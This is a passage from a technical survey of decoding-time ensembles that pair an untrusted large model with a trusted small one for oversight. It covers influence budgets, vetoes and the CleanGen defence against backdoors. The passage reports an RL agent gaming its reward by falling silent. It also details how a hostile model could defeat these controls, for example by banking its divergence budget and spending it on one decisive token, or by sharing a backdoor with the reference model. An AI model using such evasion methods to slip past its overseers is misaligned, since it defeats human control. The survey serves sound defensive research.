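
With equal weights, expected accuracy is exactly halfway between the two members' accuracies. The averages in the table that exceed this are approximations from ten drafts, and they moved towards the halfway point as the number of drafts grew. UniTE and GaC, which average token by token, scored below the halfway point when they combined different models. However, Chan and colleagues note that both methods are known to struggle when one model is much better than the other.

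Several averaging ensembles in earlier sections beat their best member, which is possible because they chose the most probable answer instead of sampling. Suppose two models answer two yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With sampling, each model has an expected accuracy of 65%, and so does their average. If each model picks its most probable answer instead, it gets one question right, while the average assigns 0.65 to the right answer on both questions and so gets both right. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a weighted combination of several models' answer distributions scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best single model.

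The same equation applies to harm. If the untrusted model always produces a harmful response and the trusted model never does, a whole-response average that weights them equally produces a harmful response half the time. A token-level average can be worse, because the untrusted model can introduce harm at every token. If the probabilities in the first column of the earlier table recur at ten positions, and one harmful token is enough to do damage, the chance of at least one harmful token is over 99%.

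It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the Monte Carlo correction and how much from the choice of rule. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the correction raised the minimum's accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0%, a gain smaller than the 3.6-point margin of error on the first figure. More accurate approximations generally went with higher accuracy for the minimum and the product, but not for the average or the maximum. Accuracy levelled off at around ten drafts. Step 4 made almost no difference, so the improvement came mainly from the weights.

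The correction is slow. Llama on its own took 0.33 seconds to write a JSON response, compared with 1.93 seconds in a token-level ensemble and 4.62 seconds with ten drafts. Models with different tokenizers need the byte-level version, which took between 76 and 155 seconds. The ensemble also cannot show the user any text until the drafts are finished, because a later disagreement can still eliminate the leading draft.

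### Diluting a large model with a small one

The product has had one test that closely resembles an oversight ensemble. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, combined a large model containing planted faults with a small one that did not have them. They used a token-level product with a fixed weight $\alpha$ for the large model, which amounts to a weighted average of the logits:

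$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{large}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{small}}$$

To plant the faults, the researchers fine-tuned public models on one of three small datasets. The first had 300 unusual pieces of code that stood in for copyrighted work, the second had 300 questions and phrases with insulting replies, and the third had 400 items of private data, such as email addresses and passwords. The small models were ordinary public models that had not been trained on the planted data, but they were not known to be free of similar faults.

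The table gives results at a sampling temperature of 0.2. The code test paired CodeLlama 13B with CodeLlama 7B, the insult test paired Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 7B, and the privacy test paired Pythia 2.8B with Pythia 160M.

| Weight of the large model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied code (8-token matches) | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding problems solved in ten tries | 49% | 50% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
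| Planted insults (8-token matches) | 5.10 | 4.73 | 3.43 | 0.68 | 0.001 | 0 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 40% | 39% | 36% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Private items leaked | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84% | 83% | 80% | 78% | 73% | 66% |

For copied code, a weight of 0.4 removed all the long matches, and the ensemble still solved nearly as many problems as the large model. But the two models were already close in ability. Where the gap was wider, removing the harm reduced performance much more. With private data, leaks didn't drop sharply until the weight fell to 0.2, and by then the ensemble had lost more than half of the large model's advantage on SciQ.

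No single weight was safe for all three faults, which is consistent with the calculation of odds. The more firmly a model has learned a harmful output, the less weight it needs to produce that output. Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning in the insult test. At a weight of 0.4, a model fine-tuned for 25 steps scored 0.033 on long matches, and one fine-tuned for 75 steps scored 0.68. An operator who tunes the weight against known faults therefore finds out little about more firmly learned faults, and even less about a model that might act deliberately.

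Li and colleagues also tried having the large model write the first two tokens by itself and the small model write the rest. Insults nearly disappeared, and the benchmark scores matched the large model's. But these benchmarks ask for a single word or a choice between given answers, so the first two tokens probably decide most of the score. On longer tasks, the small, trusted model would write nearly all of the output but have no influence on the first two tokens, which may be enough to choose between "enable" and "disable".

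### Steering with the difference between two small models

An older approach divides by one model's probabilities as well as multiplying by another's. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on inoffensive comments, the expert $P^+$, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert $P^-$. They used the ratio between the two to steer a base model $P$:

$$\tilde P(y) \propto P(y)\left(\frac{P^+(y)}{P^-(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

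With GPT-2 as the base model and $\alpha$ set to 2, the combined models generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%. The expert alone had a rate of 46%, so it was hardly a trusted model, and simply multiplying its probabilities by the base model's would probably have achieved little. The ratio of the two small models' probabilities works because it cancels what they have in common and amplifies their differences. The smallest version of GPT-2 steered the base model as well as the largest did, and training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match the best earlier method.

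Proxy-tuning, described earlier in its byte-level form, uses the same formula with $\alpha$ set to 1 and takes as its pair one model before and after instruction training. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, steered Llama 2 70B with two 7B models. Toxic responses fell from 67% to zero, and the method closed 88% of the gap between the base 70B model and the version Meta had trained directly. On code, the steered model did little better than the small expert alone. The small expert solved 69% of one set of programming problems, compared with 71% for the steered 70B model and 89% for a 70B model trained directly on code.

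For control, the main drawback of these methods is that a ratio discards the size of the trusted probability. If the expert gives a token one chance in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the formula multiplies the base model's probability by 1,000, even though both small models give the token a very low probability. The effect can be strong. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered large models to mark their final answers with four hash symbols, the models did so in more than 99.7% of responses, though they would hardly ever have done it without steering.

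*DExperts* guards against such accidents by limiting the candidates to the base model's most probable tokens, those that together hold 90% of its probability. This is reasonable if the base model is merely error-prone, but it lets an untrusted base model determine the candidates. If U gives the harmful token a probability of 0.999, that token is the only candidate, and the ensemble always emits it, whatever the small models predict.

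Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, later used the formula to make a model behave as though it had not learned certain facts. They wanted to test financial predictions on past data without the model using outcomes it had learned in training. They trained one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep. With Gemma 3 27B and two 4B models, this adds about 30% to the computation, and the large model named far fewer of the company mergers it had memorised. The method is sensitive to formatting. If one small model predicts a company's name where the other predicts a bullet mark, the difference between them reflects layout instead of knowledge, and the output can become unstable.

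Merchant and Levy also tested a version that removes the $k$ tokens on which the small models differ most in the direction of the forgotten material. It sets the probability of these tokens to zero before renormalising, so they cannot be generated however much probability the large model gives them. But a harmful token on which the small models differ too little to place it among the $k$ keeps whatever probability the large model gives it.

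## Limiting how far the untrusted model can move the output

A product with fixed weights provides no firm limit, because the untrusted model can always overcome a low weight by being more confident. An *influence budget* is a firm limit, set by the operator, on how far the combined distribution may diverge from the trusted model's. The ensemble recalculates the untrusted model's weight at every token to stay within that limit. Anchored Decoding, the most developed version, sharply reduced the copying of novels in tests, but its guarantee against a single catastrophic output is much weaker than those results suggest.

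### Near access-freeness

Influence budgets have their origin in copyright law. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarity by coincidence does not count. Vyas and colleagues turned this test into a mathematical condition, *near access-freeness*. For every protected work $C$, take a "safe" model whose training data did not include $C$. A model $P$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$,

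$$D\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le k$$

where $D$ is either KL divergence or max-divergence. In Anchored Decoding, the small model serves as the safe model for every protected work.

Vyas and colleagues contrast their condition with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. A leak of a few bits can reveal a medical diagnosis, but it is unlikely to infringe copyright, which protects a work only if it has some minimum amount of content. A limit of many bits can therefore be enough for copyright, but it is often too loose for oversight, because the choice between "enable" and "disable" is a single bit.

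The condition is also relative to what the safe model would do with the same prompt. If a prompt contains an entire protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will print it, and $P$ can do the same without using any of its budget. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, quotes the legal objection that copying a work is still infringement even if the copier could have taken it from somewhere else. An oversight budget has the same limitation, since it permits any harm that the trusted model would also cause.

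Cohen also proves that near access-freeness alone does not rule out verbatim copying. If the underlying models are trained in certain ways, Vyas and colleagues' main algorithm reproduces a training text word for word when the prompt contains only the text's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Because the condition applies to each prompt separately, a user can also recover $k$ bits of the training data with each prompt in a series. Cohen still thinks the condition may give useful protection in many natural settings.

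### Finding the weight

At each token, He and colleagues look for the distribution that is closest to the untrusted model $U$ while staying within a distance $k$ of the trusted model $T$:

$$\min_P \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, T) \le k$$

They use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits, or a factor of 2.72 in probability.

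The solution uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on divergence from $T$. Setting the derivative for each token's probability to zero gives

$$\ln \frac{P(y)}{U(y)} + \lambda \ln \frac{P(y)}{T(y)} = \text{constant}$$

and rearranging this gives a weighted geometric mean:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, T(y)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}\, U(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}$$

This is the product of experts again, but the untrusted model's weight, $\beta = 1/(1+\lambda)$, now changes from token to token. The ensemble finds it as follows:

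1. If the allowance is zero, it uses the trusted distribution unchanged.
2. If the untrusted distribution is already within the allowance, it uses that one unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it searches for the value of $\beta$ at which the divergence from $T$ equals the allowance. There is only one, because the divergence rises steadily with $\beta$. The search uses Newton's method for up to 20 steps and halves the remaining interval whenever a step lands outside it.

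The ensemble applies the temperature and other sampling settings before this search, so the limit covers the distribution from which it actually samples.

In the three-token example, T gives the harmful token a probability of 0.001. With a budget of one nat, U's weight is 0.62 if it gives the harmful token 0.90, and 0.41 if it gives 0.999. The harmful token ends up at about 22% in both cases. With fixed equal weights, it would rise from 8.8% to 51%. The budget's limit holds whatever U predicts, but 22% is still about 220 times the trusted probability, even though a one-nat budget might seem to allow only a factor of 2.72.

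### From tokens to a whole response

KL divergence obeys a chain rule. The divergence of a whole response is the average, over responses drawn from the ensemble, of the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, T_t)\Big]$$

If the token allowances add up to at most $K$, the response also stays within $K$. He and colleagues set a rate $k$ per token and a maximum length of 200 tokens, so $K = 200k$.

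A constant allowance is wasteful, because the two models agree closely at most positions and differ sharply at a few. The ensemble therefore banks what it does not use. If $a_i$ is the divergence it actually used at token $i$, counting from zero, the allowance at token $t$ is

$$k_t = \max\Big(0,\; (t+1)\,k - \sum_{i<t} a_i - \delta\Big)$$

At a rate of 1.5 nats per token, nine tokens on which the models agree exactly leave 15 nats for the tenth.

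The term $\delta$ is the *prefix debt*, a deduction that depends on the prompt. For each prompt token, the ensemble takes the log-ratio of the untrusted probability to the trusted one and counts negative values as zero. The debt is the average of the five largest results. The opening of a famous novel produces large ratios because the large untrusted model has memorised it and the small trusted one has not. With a debt of 6 nats, the trusted model writes the first four tokens alone at a rate of 1.5, or the first sixty at a rate of 0.1.

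He and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. In their tests, copying mostly began near the start of a continuation. The models also diverged more when prompted with excerpts from novels than with biography prompts or amateur stories posted online after the large model's training had ended. The amateur stories were included to check that the difference came from memorisation and not literary style.

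An untrusted model that predicts the prompt much as the trusted model does incurs no debt, whatever it predicts afterwards, so the debt helps with oversight only if the two models' predictions already differ noticeably on the prompt. Including the debt does no harm, because it can only tighten the limit, but an operator should not rely on it.

### How well it prevents copying

He et al. tested six pairs of models. The trusted model was either TinyComma (1.8 billion parameters) or Comma (7 billion), and the untrusted model was Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 4 Scout. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so the other five pairs ran at the byte level, using ByteSampler's conversion.

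The researchers prompted each ensemble with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the originals on six measures of overlap. They expressed the reduction in copying as a share of the gap between the two models, so that 0% means as much copying as the untrusted model and 100% means as little as the trusted one. A language model rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked for short biographies of 183 people and checked each factual claim against web search results.

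They compared Anchored Decoding with two other ways of combining the same models:

- **CP-Fuse** keeps the output about equally close to both models. At each token, it minimises the larger of the two divergences, taking into account how far the text so far has already favoured one model over the other. Its designers intended it for two equally good models trained on separate halves of the data.
- **TokenSwap** takes the probabilities of 110 common words, such as "the" and "because", from the small model and leaves all the others to the large one. This interrupts memorised passages at frequent intervals.

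The table gives the share of biographical claims that the search results supported, followed by the fluency score, for each method's best setting that closed at least 75% of the copying gap:

| Trusted and untrusted model | Untrusted alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma, Llama 3.1 (tokens) | 52% / 4.04 | 20% / 3.21 | 44% / 3.77 | 53% / 4.02 |
| Comma, Llama 3.1 (bytes) | 52% / 4.29 | 23% / 3.75 | 49% / 3.90 | 52% / 4.23 |
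| TinyComma, Qwen 2.5 (bytes) | 46% / 4.34 | 18% / 3.26 | 37% / 3.80 | 48% / 4.27 |
| Comma, Qwen 2.5 (bytes) | 46% / 4.34 | 25% / 3.95 | 42% / 3.98 | 49% / 4.30 |
| TinyComma, Llama 4 (bytes) | 56% / 4.53 | 27% / 3.97 | 47% / 3.75 | 56% / 4.43 |
| Comma, Llama 4 (bytes) | 56% / 4.53 | 37% / 4.30 | below 75% | 56% / 4.46 |

On their own, TinyComma scored 9% and 3.0, and Comma scored 16% and 4.1. Anchored Decoding therefore kept nearly all of the large model's advantage. By comparison, a written instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text never closed as much as 75% of the gap, and with Qwen it slightly increased copying.

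The 75% threshold slightly favors Anchored Decoding, because the operator can adjust its setting until the result only just passes. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap have no such setting, and they reduced copying by far more than 75% with the first pair. But a stricter comparison gives the same ranking. At a rate of 1.5 nats per token, Anchored Decoding copied less than either of them on all six measures and still scored 48% and 3.86.

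Neither alternative is suitable for oversight. CP-Fuse stays close to both models, so it has the same weakness as the minimum and the product. TokenSwap gives the trusted model no influence over words such as "disable".

He and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method, using the pair that shares a tokenizer. Every change to the budget made the trade-off between copying and usefulness worse:

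- A fixed allowance per token, with no banking, did worse than the adaptive one. So did letting the untrusted model write freely until the whole budget ran out and then switching to the trusted model.
- Choosing one model or the other at each token, depending on whether their divergence fitted the allowance, did worse than blending them. So did having the trusted model write only the opening.
- Removing the prefix debt did worse, and so did averaging over all the prompt tokens instead of the five largest ratios. The exact number of ratios hardly mattered.

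Limiting max-divergence instead of KL divergence gave a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factual accuracy. The researchers call limiting max-divergence a strong alternative, but they preferred KL because courts judge the overall similarity of two works rather than the appearance of a single token. That reason does not apply when a single token can cause harm.

### What a budget promises about one event

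Suppose the trusted model gives some catastrophic event a probability $q$. To find the highest probability $p$ that a KL budget of $K$ allows, sort all outputs into those that cause the event and those that do not. Sorting can only reduce the divergence, so $p$ must satisfy

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K$$

Under max-divergence, the limit is simply $p \le e^K q$. With a budget of one nat for the whole response, the two rules allow very different probabilities:

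| Probability under the trusted model | Limit with KL divergence | Limit with max-divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 0.27% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |

The KL limit is far weaker because KL is an average. An ensemble that produces the one-in-a-million event 9.5% of the time has a log-ratio of about 11.5 nats when the event occurs and slightly below zero otherwise, which averages to one nat. A hostile model can reach this limit exactly by lowering the probabilities of all the harmless outputs by the same factor. The geometric mean then preserves their proportions, so the whole KL budget goes toward making the harmful output more likely.

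Under a KL constraint, making the trusted model safer barely improves the formal guarantee. If the trusted model becomes a thousand times less likely to cause the event, the limit on the event's probability falls only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

Vyas and colleagues' inequality for KL does not rescue the guarantee. In nats, it is

$$P(E) \le e^{(1+\varepsilon)K}\, T(E) + \delta'$$

where $\delta'$ is the chance that the log-ratio differs from its average by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. In the one-in-a-million example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1.1 is enough to include the harmless outputs. The first term is then about eight in a million. But $\delta'$ is 9.5%, because the harmful event is precisely the case in which the log-ratio is far from its average.

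Max-divergence has a simple solution at each token. The ensemble scales up the untrusted distribution and cuts off every probability that exceeds its ceiling:

$$P(y) = \min\big(c\,U(y),\; e^{k}\,T(y)\big)$$

It chooses $c$ so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-token example with a one-nat budget and U at 0.90, this gives the harmful token a probability of 0.27% and splits the rest equally between the two good tokens, as U would. The ceiling limits the harmful token directly and still applies after rescaling, so rescaling cannot raise the token's probability above it.

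Over a long response, however, the effects of these per-token limits multiply. Suppose no token may have more than twice its trusted probability. A 100-token response can then be up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely as under the trusted model. If the trusted model gives each token of a 100-token harmful plan a probability of one half, it would write the whole plan about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, while the ensemble could write it every time without exceeding the limit at any step.

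### The tested budgets

He and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 20 nats per token. The table shows the results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B. The last column is $e^{-K}$. If the trusted model gives an event a probability above this threshold, the total budget allows the event to become certain. The threshold is the same for KL and max-divergence.

| Nats per token | Total over 200 tokens | Longest copied run (words) | Supported claims | Fluency | Events that could become certain |
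|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted alone | 0 | 1.7 | 9% | 3.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.6 | 10% | 3.1 | above 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 24% | 3.5 | above 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1.5 | 300 | 1.7 | 48% | 3.9 | above 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 53% | 4.0 | above 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 20 | 4,000 | 10.6 | 54% | 4.0 | above 7 × 10⁻¹⁷³⁸ |
| Untrusted alone | no limit | 10.7 | 52% | 4.0 | all |

The token-level result in the earlier comparison corresponds to a budget of 5 nats per token. At that budget, measured copying fell by about 80%, but the formal limit rules out almost nothing an operator might worry about. Even the smallest budget allows an event that the trusted model gives a probability of two in a billion to become certain. With that budget, the ensemble was barely more accurate than TinyComma alone.

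The reduction in copying is still real, and the way the KL budget works explains much of it. Reciting a passage requires every token to be right. Suppose the trusted model gives each of 200 tokens in a passage a probability of 5%, so that making any one of them certain uses 3 nats. At a rate of 1.5 nats per token, the ensemble can raise each token's probability to only about 70%, and the chance of reciting all 200 is at most about $10^{-31}$. The total KL budget alone would allow the full recitation about half the time. The protection is stronger than that because the ensemble enforces the budget along every possible text, not just on average. Once the output departs from the passage, the large model may also fail to return to it and continue with something original.

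This protection does not cover a harmful act that depends on one token. If the models agree on the first nine tokens, the tenth can use all 15 nats, and making a one-in-a-million token certain takes only 13.8. The ensemble would then use the untrusted distribution unchanged. Banking makes this possible in the max-divergence version too, since 15 nats allows a token's probability to rise by a factor of more than three million. An untrusted model could build up an allowance by writing ordinary text.

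At a budget of 1.5 nats per token, the ensemble solved 49% of a set of programming problems, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 alone and 2% for TinyComma, the trusted model. Since this budget allows many correct programs that TinyComma could not write, it must also allow many flawed ones. The budget also suppresses facts that only the large model has learned. In the biographies, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as the budget grew, but slowly for obscure ones.

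A useful guarantee would require a much smaller budget. Suppose the trusted model causes a certain harm once in a billion responses and the operator can accept once in a million. Under max-divergence, the budget for the whole response is then ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is about a third of the smallest total that He and colleagues tested. Such a small budget might still be useful if the ensemble could use it only on a few decisive tokens, such as the choice of method in a proof. Their experiments on novels and biographies can't show whether it would be, because both tasks call for small improvements throughout the text.

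The budget also resets with every response. Kalai and colleagues, whose consensus sampling gives a guarantee similar to a max-divergence budget, warn that risk can accumulate over repeated use. An agent that calls the ensemble fifty times during one task receives fifty budgets. To limit the whole task, the operator would have to share one budget across all the calls, which leaves even less for each.

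### When the trusted model is an imitator

Each of these limits multiplies, or otherwise depends on, the trusted model's own probability of causing harm. Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this probability may not be small enough in unfamiliar situations. They study reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to earn a reward and usually penalise it for diverging from a base model. The base model is an imitator, because it learned to predict what people write.

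A model can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people being imitated. Suppose those people would never do a certain thing, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. A second model that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never would. This can happen because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Max-divergence does, but using it would require a limit on how far the imitator overstates the probability of anything people might do, and training on their text does not provide one.

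The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen, giving simpler explanations more weight. Any explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts single-minded pursuit of the reward. Both fit all the data from before the event equally well. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give the variant at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. A model can therefore switch to that behaviour after the event with a total divergence from the imitator of only about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

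More training data hardly helps. As the simplest new events occur in the data, the simplest one still to come becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL with max-divergence does not help either, because the variant's share limits the ratio for every output, not only the average.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral, an open model, as both the base model and the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers capped the total KL divergence per episode at 10 or 20 nats.

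With a 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. This led the student to fall silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which received half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. After that, the base model predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a 10-nat limit, the agent fell silent only part of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

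A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to count the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

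The smallest total budget that He and colleagues tested was also 20 nats. It barely changed the trusted model's biographies, because Llama was writing as it normally would. In the teaching experiment, the agent had learned where to use the budget. The same limit can therefore look very strict when the untrusted model is cooperative but prove loose when that model optimises against it. The teaching experiment is more relevant to oversight ensembles, which rely on a small trusted model because the large one may be hostile.

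There are good reasons not to treat the theorem as conclusive. No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment did not test whether earning a high reward makes a behaviour simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It also resulted in bad teaching, not a catastrophe. Finally, the theorem shows that a dangerous strategy can fit within the budget, not that an untrusted model will find it. This last point matters only if the operator is willing to make an assumption about the untrusted model.

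An operator might also rely on direct evidence about the trusted model, which avoids the gap between the model and the people it imitates. If the model's probability of harm is one in a billion in the situations that matter, the max-divergence inequality applies regardless of how people would behave. But testing can hardly establish such a low figure, because a thousand harmless responses are consistent with a rate of one in a thousand, and the theorem concerns situations that no test has included.

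Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of trusted model. Instead of averaging over the plausible explanations of human behaviour, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

$$\nu(y) = \min_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \nu_j(y)$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the explanations that remain plausible given the data. If the true explanation is among them, the probability $\nu$ assigns to an action is never higher than the probability that the people would take it, so any model within a given KL budget of $\nu$ is also within that budget of the people themselves. If the people would never take an action, both $\nu$ and any model within a finite KL budget of it assign that action zero probability.

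These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, it asks less often as it learns, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Several trusted models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on similar text might all overlook the same possibility.

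## Vetoes and abstention

An influence budget changes the distribution before the ensemble samples from it. With a veto, the untrusted model first proposes an output, which the ensemble then accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the ensemble can use the trusted model's output, let the untrusted model try again, return nothing or ask a person. The choice of fallback matters as much as the test for rejecting outputs, because only some fallbacks preserve the limit on harm.

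### A veto on single tokens

The acceptance rule of speculative decoding makes a simple veto. The untrusted model U draws a token $x$, and the ensemble accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a\,T(x)}{U(x)}\right)$$

A rejected token is replaced with one drawn from the trusted model T. The number $a \ge 1$ sets how far U may exceed T before the veto begins to act.

The ensemble can emit $x$ in two ways. U may propose it and the veto may let it through, which happens with probability $\min(U(x), aT(x))$ and therefore at most $aT(x)$. Or the veto may reject U's proposal and T may draw $x$, which adds at most $T(x)$. If $A$ is the overall acceptance rate, then

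$$P(x) = \min\big(U(x), a\,T(x)\big) + (1-A)\,T(x) \le (a+1)\,T(x)$$

In the three-token example, T gives the harmful token a probability of 0.001 and U gives it 0.90. With $a = 1$, the ensemble accepts about 10% of U's proposals, and the harmful token's probability is 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.001, or 0.19%. With $a = 2$, it is 0.29%. If U raises the token's probability to 0.999, these figures become 0.20% and 0.30%, compared with 50% under the renormalised minimum.

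Standard speculative decoding uses a different fallback. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, draw the replacement from the residual, a distribution proportional to $\max(0, T(x) - U(x))$. This contains only the probability that U's accepted proposals have not already supplied. With $a = 1$, the two parts add up to

$$P(x) = \min(U(x), T(x)) + \big(T(x) - \min(U(x), T(x))\big) = T(x)$$

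The output distribution is exactly the trusted model's, as in all lossless decoding. No other fallback could change that, because if no token may exceed its trusted probability and the probabilities must sum to one, every token must have exactly its trusted probability. A useful ensemble must therefore set a higher limit on token probabilities or sometimes return nothing.

Leviathan and colleagues also describe a higher limit on token probabilities, which they call lenience. It uses the acceptance rule with $a > 1$ and the same residual, so no token's probability can exceed $aT(x)$. In the example with $a = 2$, the residual is a better fallback than a fresh draw from T because it gives the harmful token a probability of 0.20% instead of 0.29%.

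Suppose T gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, while U gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With this version, the ensemble picks the right token 60% of the time at $a = 2$ and 90% of the time at $a = 3$, as often as U alone. But at $a = 3$, a token to which T gives a probability of 0.001 can never exceed 0.3%. Over a long response, the factors of $a$ multiply, just as per-token budgets do.

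To speed up generation, Leviathan and colleagues had a 77-million-parameter model draft translations for an 11-billion-parameter one. Raising $a$ from 1 to 10 increased the acceptance rate from 62% to 84% and the speed-up from 2.5 to 5 times. In an oversight ensemble, the large model drafts and the small one checks, so the veto slows generation.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) isolated the effect of the ceiling in an experiment that paired a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 0.5-billion-parameter drafting model on Python problems. A rule that blended the two models wherever the small one was overconfident solved 50–66% of the problems, depending on the setting. A rule with a ceiling on severe overconfidence solved 75–76% at every setting, about as many as the large model alone. The drafting model was poor but cooperative, and the test measured only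 quality, but the results suggest that capping severe overconfidence matters more than the proportions of the blend.

A simpler veto ignores U's probabilities and accepts any token to which T gives enough probability, such as at least 5% of that of T's most probable token. In the example the threshold is 0.035, so the ensemble never emits the harmful token, whatever U predicts. However, *Revisiting Lossy Verification* shows that the output then follows the distribution of the drafting model, here U, restricted to the permitted tokens and rescaled. U can therefore make any permitted token certain, including a harmful one that T gives 4%. The ensemble also can't emit a good token that falls below the threshold. In the paper's tests, one veto of this kind was 0.4 points less accurate than the checking model under the same threshold on GSM8K, and 6.7 points less accurate on AIME, a much harder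 mathematics competition.

### A threshold against backdoors

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early veto of this general kind, designed to stop backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a small part of a model's training data, so that a trigger in the prompt sets off unwanted behaviour. A backdoored model gives the tokens of that behaviour much higher probabilities than a model without the backdoor.

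CleanGen lets the suspect model draft four tokens, and a reference model then reads them in one pass. At the first token whose probability is at least 20 times higher under the suspect model, CleanGen discards the rest of the draft and uses the reference model's token. The two models must share a tokenizer. The table shows how often five published attacks succeeded:

| Planted behaviour | No defence | Speculative decoding | CleanGen |
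|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 38% | 2% |
| An added line of code | 45% | 46% | 0% |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Harmful replies over several turns | 65% | 85% | 2% |
| Harmful replies in a single turn | 77% | 74% | 3% |

Ordinary speculative decoding barely helped overall, as expected if the backdoored model is the target. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on harmless prompts, and scores on a test of conversational quality hardly changed. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average as without CleanGen. Checking every token separately raised this to 1.85 times, and drafting twenty at a time raised it to 1.93 times because CleanGen had to discard more text.

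Even when the reference model had a different attacker's backdoor, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. However, if both models shared a backdoor, it would produce similar probabilities in each, and the test would not detect it.

If the ensemble samples its tokens, the threshold guarantees that no token's probability exceeds 21 times what the reference model gives it, by the same proof as before. A token to which the reference model gives more than 5% can therefore become certain. But the experiments used greedy decoding, which removes this guarantee. Suppose the suspect model's most likely token has a probability of 0.15, and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is only 15, so the token passes, and greedy decoding emits it every time, a hundred times as often as the reference model would by sampling.

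The five attacks also predate the defence, so none of the backdoored models had been trained to keep its ratios low. The suspect models had 7 billion parameters, and the reference models that Li, Xu and colleagues compared had 7 or 13 billion. The results are good evidence that a ratio test catches conspicuous backdoors, but little evidence of how well a much weaker model could oversee a strong one.

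### The danger of trying again

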